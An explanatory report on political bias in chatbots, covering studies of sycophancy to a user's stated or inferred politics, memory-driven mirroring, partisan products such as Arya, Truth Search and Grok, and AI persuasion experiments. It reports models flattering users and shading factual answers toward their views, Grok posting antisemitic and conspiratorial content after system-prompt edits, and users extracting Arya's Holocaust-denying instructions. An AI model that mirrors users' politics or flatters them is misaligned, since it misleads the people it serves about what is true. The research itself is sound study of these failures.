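*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam, isolates the effect of a user's stated identity on chatbots' answers. They collected 30,990 responses in April 2026 from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The main comparison used the 500 Pew poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. They varied only a line before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

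For each question, the researchers used the same Wasserstein distance as Santurkar and colleagues to check whether the model's answer was closer to the distribution of answers among Democrats or among Republicans. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| What the model is told about the asker | Questions on which its answer is closer to Democrats (range across six models) | How often it names the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants (average) |
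|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

One conservative line of text put all six models closer to Republicans than to Democrats on most of the questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass Test, every model except GPT-4o crossed from the left of the scale to the right. Measured by the change in distance, the conservative line shifted the models toward Republicans about eight times as far, on average, as the progressive line shifted them toward Democrats.

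Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the imbalance to what models infer about users when told nothing about them. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format. If a model expects such a person to want left-leaning answers, learning that the user is conservative would change that expectation, but learning that the user is progressive would not. Tests that find a left lean would then partly be measuring how models mirror the tester. The researchers treat the models' statements about the asker with caution because a model's description of its own behaviour may not match the computation behind it.

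A simpler explanation is a ceiling on how far left the models can move. A model that is already closer to Democrats on three-quarters of the questions can move closer to them only on the remaining quarter. A rough calculation from the middle of each range in the table supports this. The conservative line lowers the share from about 74% to 29%, and the progressive line raises it from about 74% to 89%, so each covers roughly three-fifths of the available room. The eightfold ratio comes from the distance measure, which has its own limit, because a model that already picks the most common Democratic answer gets no closer to Democrats by moving further left. Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest right for a conservative and least far left for a progressive, and they note that a ceiling would produce the same pattern.

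Both explanations can be true. A ceiling explains why the progressive line changes little, but not why the models start so close to the ceiling. They might start there because they assume the asker is an academic, and the researchers ran a small test of this. On the 30 most partisan questions, they told the models that the asker was an ordinary American, a retiree filling in a mailed survey, or a student doing homework. The student description made practically no difference. The other two moved the answers to the right, but less than a tenth as far as the conservative Republican description did. If the left lean were mainly a response to an imagined academic, describing the asker as an ordinary American should have reduced it much more.

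The default tilt is therefore real, as Törnberg and Schimmel say. By their count, 36 statements on the Political Compass Test lean right and 20 lean left, so a model that merely tended to agree would score slightly right of centre, not left. But their experiment shows that a model's score can't be treated as a fixed position that every user will meet.

Another objection is that the phrase "as a conservative Republican" works as an instruction to write a conservative answer. The researchers accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but they doubt it explains all of it, because the models also named a preferred answer for an asker who had given no instruction. The user gets a different answer either way, but a user who asks for a conservative view is less likely to mistake it for a neutral one.

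Other work suggests the effect is widespread. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million election answers in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" changed the models' answers to varying degrees. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites research on Brazilian politics in which many models moved toward whichever ideology the user declared.

### Inside people's own accounts

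Few people tell a chatbot they are a progressive Democrat, so researchers at Princeton University examined what ChatGPT tells people through their own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) covers the last four days before the midterm elections and 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions about candidates, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news.

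ChatGPT answered each question four times per person, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so two answers with different settings will differ somewhat even if memory has no effect. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

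With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the ratings are spread. That is a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice were outright endorsements, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

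The average change was small, but some individuals' ratings changed more. For one Republican in Ohio, whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who was worried about democracy, it went from 0 to −3, and ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. Mirroring removed a slant toward the Democrats in the first case and introduced one in the second. These are selected examples, and some of each difference may be ordinary variation between answers.

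The results are preliminary, and they measure only the effect of memory. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name, approximate location and usage data. The questions were also neutral and written by political scientists, whereas a user's own wording might contain stronger cues.

The average may be small partly because many chat histories reveal little about politics. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students then compared political explanations that models had written with and without their chat history. Chat history made the explanations reflect a student's views more closely only if the model had inferred those views correctly. According to the students, GPT-4.1 Mini inferred their views at least somewhat accurately for 71%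 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. When the inference was accurate, mirroring rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

General agreeableness did not depend on such insight. With a memory profile condensed from the students' histories, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more likely to side with the user in personal disputes, and Claude Sonnet 4 became 33% more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a newer model than the other two, showed no significant change.

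### Simulated users who argue their case

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *AI Pandering*, where they replaced human users with a language model from DeepSeek. The model played five political characters, from an anti-establishment progressive to a populist right-wing activist, in three tones. The characters argued for their views on immigration, elections and vaccines in a series of short messages, but never named their ideology. A character ended the conversation with one code word if it judged that it had convinced the chatbot, and with another if it gave up.

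ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. Both chatbots also recommended different news outlets to different characters, and Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did. Restaurant recommendations also followed stereotypes. ChatGPT suggested health food and vegan restaurants to the progressive character more often than to any other.

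ChatGPT's answers to factual questions also varied with the user's politics, but only on some subjects. After the conversations, the researchers asked it whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It gave a flat "no" to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time, but to the right-wing activist only about 60–70% of the time. Many of the remaining answers acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT told almost everyone that vaccines do not do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming did not change with the user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers where they can hedge without saying something outright false.

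The gap between this study and the Princeton audit has several likely causes. A simulated activist argues at length for a consistent position, which gives the chatbot far more evidence of the user's ideology than most people's saved memories would. The activist also keeps pressing until it wins the argument, gives up or runs out of turns, whereas a person who asks one neutral question about the Ohio Senate race puts no such pressure on the chatbot. The results are also hard to compare because coming to agree with a user during an argument is a bigger change than shifting the emphasis of a single answer, and a percentage of conversations can't be converted into standard deviations. Finally, the simulated users talked to GPT-4o, while the Princeton participants used ChatGPT as it was in late 2026, and OpenAI may have reduced the problem in between.

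Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper limit for natural conversations. The Princeton figure is closer to what an average user gets from a plain question. It may be too low for people who argue with a chatbot at length, and nobody has measured how many people argue with chatbots about politics that way.

Bisbee and colleagues also looked for mirroring in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the vocabulary in 7,674 political conversations from −1, for terms that liberals favour, to +1, for terms that conservatives favour. A one-point difference in the user's score went with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's, even after the researchers removed requests for one-sided writing. This shows that chatbots pick up partisan language from real users as well as simulated ones. But using the same terms is weaker evidence of mirroring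 than expressing the same opinions, since a chatbot can use the phrase "voter fraud" while explaining that it is rare.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbots also made people rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The change in attitudes came from the one-sided selection of facts, while the flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

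But these chatbots had special instructions to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models in the same research had no effect on political attitudes. The harm therefore depends on how much more agreeable a chatbot is than usual.

Outside politics, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a personal conflict and, according to Tech Policy Press, more convinced that they were right. The experiments compared it with a model built to avoid sycophancy, so they can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

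Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 participants to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving on average 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, users who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% had expected the gap to grow.

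One explanation is that a slanted adviser can still be informative. The chatbot mentioned some opposing arguments and relevant facts that people had not considered, and the gap narrowed more when it mentioned more of them. The conversations also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. The effect was weaker with the extra-sycophantic chatbot, as Rathje and colleagues' results would suggest, but its users did not end up further apart than people without a chatbot by any statistically detectable amount. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the opening replies of 102 other models were, on average, about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot's.

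This is good evidence that a flattering chatbot doesn't always drive people to extremes, but it is weaker evidence about partisan politics, because most of the 30 tasks were economic decisions in which people had no party loyalty to defend. If a chatbot has information only about which way someone is leaning on an investment, it has no political identity to mirror.

In a study closer to everyday political argument, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from objective to extremely sycophantic. People changed their ratings of the proposals in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the model without special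 instructions, but this difference became uncertain once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

The participants liked the objective version least, rating it 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the most sycophantic version. But making the ordinary model more sycophantic did not make it more popular, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment people found the more sycophantic chatbot less enjoyable and less useful. Rathje and colleagues found that people clearly preferred sycophantic chatbots, but they were comparing them with chatbots that openly challenged people. The experiments suggest that users dislike contradiction more than they want flattery, and that ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as most people want.

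The experiments' results conflict more seriously on whether people notice the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that experienced users expect a chatbot to take their side and so discount its agreement. They support this with their finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others. But Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People may allow for a chatbot's flattery when discussing an investment, yet mistake an answer that matches their own views for a neutral one when discussing politics.

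## Chatbots built for one political side

The company behind a partisan chatbot chooses its political side, whereas a chatbot that mirrors its users can give a conservative and a progressive different answers. The company can train a model further on partisan text, write political views into the system prompt, or limit the websites the chatbot searches. Some companies combine these methods.

### Changing the model, the instructions or the sources

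Further training works much like the rest of post-training, except that the sample answers favour one side. The expensive part of building a model, training it on web text, is already done by then. Because that text contains arguments for every side, a small set of examples can change which arguments the model tends to give.

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, demonstrated this with a model called RightWingGPT, which he designed to favour free markets, traditional family values and larger defence budgets. He put together 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects, partly inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. He enlarged the collection by having an OpenAI model rephrase the questions, and used it to train a close relative of the original ChatGPT. The computing cost less than $300. RightWingGPT scored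 right of centre on quizzes he had kept out of its training.

Rozado later trained two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, LeftWingGPT and a new RightWingGPT, for about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political* (Mowshowitz, 2024). He trained the left-wing model on publications such as The New Yorker and the right-wing one on publications such as National Review. The tilt appeared in the models' writing as well as in quizzes. When Rozado compared that writing with speeches in Congress, each model's vocabulary leaned toward the party he had aimed for.

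Training on political text doesn't automatically have this effect. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes training several models on eight datasets, some political and some not, and comparing about 3,000 sets of quiz results. The type of dataset made no significant difference to the results. Rozado's examples probably worked because they argued consistently for one side and because many were answers to quiz questions.

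Further training usually gives a model a political position more thoroughly than instructions do, but it can also weaken the model's reasoning and unintentionally change its other views. Tree of Woe, a right-wing blog, describes a custom model, Cosmarch, that became sceptical of vaccines after its builder taught it to reason like a right-wing philosopher. This is one builder's anecdote, but it is plausible because opinions that often appear together in the training text are likely to shift together.

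A system prompt is cheaper and faster, since the operator can rewrite it within minutes. Arya, the default chatbot of the far-right social network Gab, apparently once had a blunt one. Gilbert reports in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that users who asked Arya for its instructions got a list that included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines." Chatbots sometimes invent such lists, so this is good but not conclusive evidence of what Gab wrote.

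Restricting a chatbot's sources changes the text it retrieves but not the model itself. It is also cheap. In an experiment described below, chatbots that searched only left-leaning or right-leaning news sites cost the researchers about 48 cents per participant in search fees. The method's weakness is that the same model still interprets what it finds.

### Three conservative products in the Brookings test

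Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. Five were mainstream products: ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok. The other two were Arya and Truth Search, which is the search tool of Truth Social, President Trump's social network. The quizzes were the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, which has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

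The researchers asked each question in a new chat, generated three answers and entered the most common one into the quiz. If a chatbot refused to answer, they told it again, up to five times, to pick an option. Gemini kept refusing, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in many cases.

| Chatbot | Political Compass Test | Pew's quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Arya | The most conservative of the chatbots on both scales | "Faith and flag conservative", the group furthest to the right |
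| Truth Search | Liberal on both scales | "Outsider left" |
| Grok | Clearly further right than in tests from 2024 | "Establishment liberal" |

Arya also rated Democrats at 20 out of 100 and Republicans at 70, while nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them. Brookings takes these results as a sign that further training worked, but Gab has not published how it trained Arya, and the system prompt may explain some of the effect.

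Arya's answers were inconsistent. On 42.5% of the 80 questions, its three answers were not all the same, and sometimes all three differed. It also garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Its far-right score was based only on the most common answer to each question, a method that Brookings acknowledges hides inconsistency. Someone who asked Arya a question once could have got an answer quite different from the one in the results.

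Truth Search, which Truth Social introduced in August 2025, had the opposite problem, since its sources were conservative but its answers were not. It used technology from the AI search company Perplexity, which lets its customers choose the sources, according to CCStartup's *Truth Social’s new AI search doesn’t back up Trump’s claims* (2025). Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reported that Truth Search's results seemed to come from a narrow set of outlets that usually support Trump.

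In the Brookings test, Truth Search cited the same handful of outlets for every question, even when those outlets had published little on the subject. When asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting and others on subjects such as Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. Articles on those other subjects couldn't have supplied a position on broadcasting, so the answer probably came from the model's earlier training.

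Relevant conservative sources don't guarantee a conservative answer either. Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* reports that The Bulwark, a political website, asked Truth Search whether Trump's tariffs cost Americans money. Truth Search said yes, because importers pass on most of the cost through higher prices. Conservative outlets also report prices and court rulings, and a model can take the facts from an article without adopting its slant. A partisan company that rents a general-purpose model may therefore give its users much the same answers as other chatbots do, but cite different sources.

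### Far right in a quiz, left-leaning in an explanation

The Washington Post's June 2026 test seems to contradict the Brookings result for Arya, which Gab advertises as having "Christian values and conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers and 40% of Grok's contained only left-leaning arguments. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, adds that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often.

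Both findings can be true because the tests set different tasks. In a quiz, the model picks one of a few fixed options, and a modest amount of training on similar statements can change which it picks. The Post asked for an explanation of no more than 30 words, which draws on much more of what the model has learned, including patterns that a company's partisan examples may not have changed. Gab has a reason to care about quizzes. Its chief executive, Andrew Torba, promoted Arya to users as the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing part of the Political Compass, according to FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism.

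The instructions also differed. Brookings used the chatbots as ordinary customers do, with whatever system prompt the company had written. The Post used the developer interface and supplied its own system prompt, which covered length and style but not politics. The Post may therefore have tested Arya without Gab's instructions, which could be partly responsible for its conservatism. The companies may also have changed their models between the two tests, and some of the Post's questions concerned positions that few conservatives hold. We can't tell how much each of these differences mattered without a test of the same version of Arya under both sets of instructions.

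Arya often leans left on ordinary policy questions such as taxes or health care, as mainstream chatbots do, but it is not a moderate product. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested how chatbots and AI companions might contribute to radicalisation. The institute's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) reports that Arya gave the vast majority of the high-risk responses, and that the design of the chatbot mattered more than what users typed. Gab's choices have evidently had a large effect on how Arya handles extreme subjects.

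### What an owner can change overnight

Grok shows that an owner can change a chatbot's politics quickly, and that the results can be bad. Musk promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but early versions were not conservative. In 2024, Mowshowitz reported that Grok's "fun mode" had tested as more liberal than the median model.

In May 2025, Grok began posting unprompted replies on Musk's social network X about "white genocide", the false claim that a genocide of white South Africans is under way. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Platformer reported in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* that somebody had also changed the system prompt before a misinformation incident that February. Computer scientists told the news site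 404 Media, in discussing the May episode, that someone would edit the prompt to change a chatbot's output very fast, without regard for the rest of its behaviour.

The changes in July 2025 were deliberate. When a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates instead. Brookings also describes a New York Times analysis in which Grok's answers to more than half of the political questions tested moved right between the May and July versions, especially on government and the economy.

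Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to further training, but xAI had also changed the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that the new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The same month, it produced antisemitic posts and briefly called itself "Mecha-Hitler". But Roose points out in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that Grok at other times told users that humans are changing the climate and that the right commits more political violence than the left.

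Krugman argues in *The Road to MechaHitler* that this failure was almost inevitable. He says that chatbots mostly summarise expert opinion on subjects such as climate and economic policy, and that Republicans have rejected that opinion, so the only way to move Grok to the right was to make it accept conspiracy theories. This reasonably explains why it is hard to change a chatbot's answers on questions of fact. It is less convincing on questions of value, because a chatbot can argue for lower taxes or tighter immigration rules without denying any evidence. RightWingGPT's creator mostly aimed for such positions.

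Roose quotes a more general explanation from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who calls controlling a model's many subtle answers "a leading-edge technical problem". A developer can test a new instruction on a few questions, but millions of users will ask others. The Grok episodes were easy to notice because Grok posts in public and its answers were so strange. Users might not notice a smaller change that was made carefully and appeared only in private conversations.

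### Do people choose a chatbot that shares their politics?

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether people would choose a partisan chatbot and what they would learn from it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a left-leaning or right-leaning persona and restricted its web searches to news outlets on that side. Both versions also had to use fact-checking websites such as Snopes where possible.

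In one of their two experiments, 293 Americans chose which of two chatbots would help them check eight political headlines. The researchers listed some of each chatbot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, without calling either chatbot liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did three-quarters of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

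Political preference clearly affected the choice, but no neutral chatbot was available. In real life, a conservative who dislikes The Guardian doesn't have to pick a chatbot that searches Breitbart, and people with more options may prefer something else. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans rate anonymous political answers, people liked neutral ones best, even over answers that matched their own party, Hall told the Post.

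People seem to sort themselves by politics when they know a chatbot's brand. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed nearly 1.7 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The difference can't simply reflect which party's supporters use X, because users there could ask either chatbot by mentioning its account in a post.

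A chatbot's name can also affect how much people trust it. *@Grok Is This True?* includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. These results fit the preference for neutral answers if people judge a brand by its reputation but an anonymous answer by its content.

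### Do people learn less from the other side's chatbot?

In the other experiment by He and colleagues, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, then checked four with each chatbot and rated them again. On average, trust rose by 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected a false one. For false headlines, seeing the chatbot as politically close made no detectable difference. For true headlines, trust rose slightly less when a chatbot people saw as politically distant confirmed a headline that favoured the other side.

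People therefore learned from partisan chatbots of either kind, at least about specific claims, but the chatbots also misled them when they were wrong. Trust in true headlines fell by almost a point after a chatbot called them false. The right-leaning chatbot made this mistake a little more often, confirming 80–86% of true headlines across the two experiments, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one. Both would probably have done worse without the instruction to use fact-checking sites, which a company that wanted to mislead its users could leave out.

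Letting people choose their own chatbot may leave slightly more disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Among people who chose, both groups initially placed similar trust in true headlines from reputable news agencies. After correct fact-checks, both trusted the headlines more, but conservatives trusted them a little less than liberals did. The researchers suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites like Snopes may explain some of this gap.

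On X, Grok and Perplexity sometimes gave users contradictory verdicts. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Choosing a chatbot by its political reputation did not guarantee agreeable answers, however. Republicans who preferred Grok still saw their own side criticized, because both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican accounts as inaccurate.

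### Chatbot use by party in 2026

Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate. In a February 2026 Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them, counting independents who lean toward a party. Democrats are somewhat more likely to use AI at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans did so at least weekly in late 2025.

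EMI Research Solutions (2026) asked Americans how familiar they were with each of the major chatbot brands, and their answers did not divide along party lines.

| Chatbot | Republicans very or extremely familiar with it | Democrats very or extremely familiar with it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini | 38% | 37% |
| Copilot | 26% | 25% |
| Claude | 19% | 19% |
| Grok | 18% | 15% |

The largest gap, for Grok, is only three percentage points. These figures measure familiarity rather than use, and the company's results varied a lot depending on where it recruited respondents, but a large move by conservatives to Grok would probably still have shown up in them. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) puts Grok's total share at 8% of adults.

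The companies' reputations are diverging faster than people are becoming familiar with their products. In the poll reported by Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Yet OpenAI's models had the strongest left-leaning slant in both the Post's test and the user ratings. People evidently don't judge an AI company mainly by the politics of its chatbot's answers. Axios suggests that Trump's support for the industry may have reassured Republicans, while Democrats worry more about jobs and wages.

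In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help decide how to vote. That limits the audience for a chatbot whose main attraction is its politics.

### Will chatbots divide like cable news?

American cable news split into channels with loyal audiences on the left and right, and chatbots could split the same way. Rozado argued in 2023 that a chatbot with an obvious slant would attract people looking for confirmation of their views and drive others toward products friendlier to their own. His own experiment showed that almost anyone could afford to make one. Mowshowitz expects companies to avoid controversy at first and then, under commercial pressure, to tell customers what they want to hear.

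Political groups can speed up the sorting by telling supporters which chatbot is on their side. In March 2026, the MRC (2026), a conservative campaign group, asked six chatbots about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demands on AI contractors and accused all except Grok of bias against the military. Social networks can also introduce a chatbot to people who weren't looking for one. Someone who already reads Truth Social can use Truth Search without comparing it with ChatGPT.

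One argument against a split is that people use chatbots for much more than news. In Pew's survey, about four in ten adults used them to search for information and 38% of workers used them for their jobs, while 13% of adults used them to get news. A cable news channel sells mostly politics, so it can prosper by pleasing one side. A person who needs help with a spreadsheet has little reason to accept a worse chatbot because it shares their views on abortion. Arya's garbled quiz answers suggest that such a chatbot could be considerably worse.

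Partisan companies also struggle to match general products without depending on them. Training RightWingGPT was cheap because OpenAI had already paid to build the underlying model. Truth Search depends on Perplexity, and its answers were not conservative. As long as partisan brands rely on the same few general models, they are likely to have much of the same default tilt, which makes chatbots more likely to converge politically than to fragment.

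The evidence from 2026 suggests that people choose chatbots more for general usefulness than for politics. The large products have users from both parties, and the openly partisan ones have not attracted a visible share of the public. The best evidence that people sort by party is the difference between Grok and Perplexity users on X. But those users were checking political claims on a political platform, where a chatbot's reputation probably matters more than it does at work. Sorting could become more common if people start asking chatbots about politics more often, particularly since many could use one chatbot for work and another for news.

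A few broad products could also divide the public by personalising their answers. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let users personalise it, because people disagree about what neutral means. Conservatives and progressives could then both get more agreeable political answers without switching to a partisan rival.

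## How conversation with a chatbot changes political attitudes

Slanted chatbot answers affect public decisions only if they change what people think. Every reader of a leaflet against a higher minimum wage gets the same arguments, so its writers have to pick the two or three that suit most people. A chatbot making the same case can ask why a reader supports the increase and respond to that reason. If the reader says a local warehouse raised its pay and nobody lost a job, the chatbot can explain why a warehouse might differ from a café. It can also supply far more facts than a leaflet can hold, and continue for as long as the reader keeps replying.

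Political campaigns usually change few minds. Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chatbots have often had larger effects in survey experiments, where researchers assign people a conversation and question them before and after it.

### A conversation compared with a written message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in points between these final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive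 conversation.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking with it, and the message moved opinions about two-thirds as much as a conversation did. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, 2.9 fewer than a conversation with it. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved them by 6.9 points, 3.6 fewer than a conversation.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. Their studies were smaller than the British experiment, and a gain of three points is easy to miss in a small sample. The British experiment is therefore better evidence that conversation adds to persuasion.

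The setting was artificial because the researchers paid the participants and chose the subject. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they continued for seven on average, so many of them must have found the discussion interesting. But they had all signed up to take surveys, and nobody knows how many other people would spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about politics.

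### Candidates and ballot measures

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's minds about candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each participant first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the chatbot built its case around that. The researchers also ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

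| Vote | Participants | Effect on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 3.9 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 points toward Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | About 10 points among opposition voters |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | 501 | More than 10 points |

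The figures for the three elections come from Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Conversations about Canadian and Polish candidates moved opinions roughly as much as those about the ballot measure, so the contrast in the table isn't simply between issues and candidates. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This fits their finding that people who were more involved in politics moved less in every experiment. But the three countries also differ in their party systems and in how polarised they are, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

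In the American election, chatbots that discussed a candidate's policies were more persuasive than those that discussed the candidate's character.

A small average shift could come entirely from committed supporters moving from 100 to 98, which would change no votes. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The chatbots shifted those answers by about 2 percentage points in the United States, and by roughly 10 points in Canada and Poland among people who had initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. The researchers explained the experiment to participants before election day to avoid influencing real votes, so nobody knows whether any of these changes would have affected how people voted.

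According to Waldron, the effect on likely Trump voters was roughly four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Lin and colleagues wrote more cautiously in their published replies to reviewers that the effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the United States. These descriptions can both be right because the advertisements had a very small effect, and four times that is still small. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign would first have to get its opponents' supporters to talk to its chatbot, which Lin and colleagues call a major challenge.

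### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Comparing a chatbot in one study with advertisements in another is risky because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both in the same experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Across two experiments with 19,145 participants, seven models argued about two proposals. One would raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the other would let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

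A video of up to a minute, in which a human advocate argued for the lower fees, raised support for them by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers estimated the video's effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier study. They put it at 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

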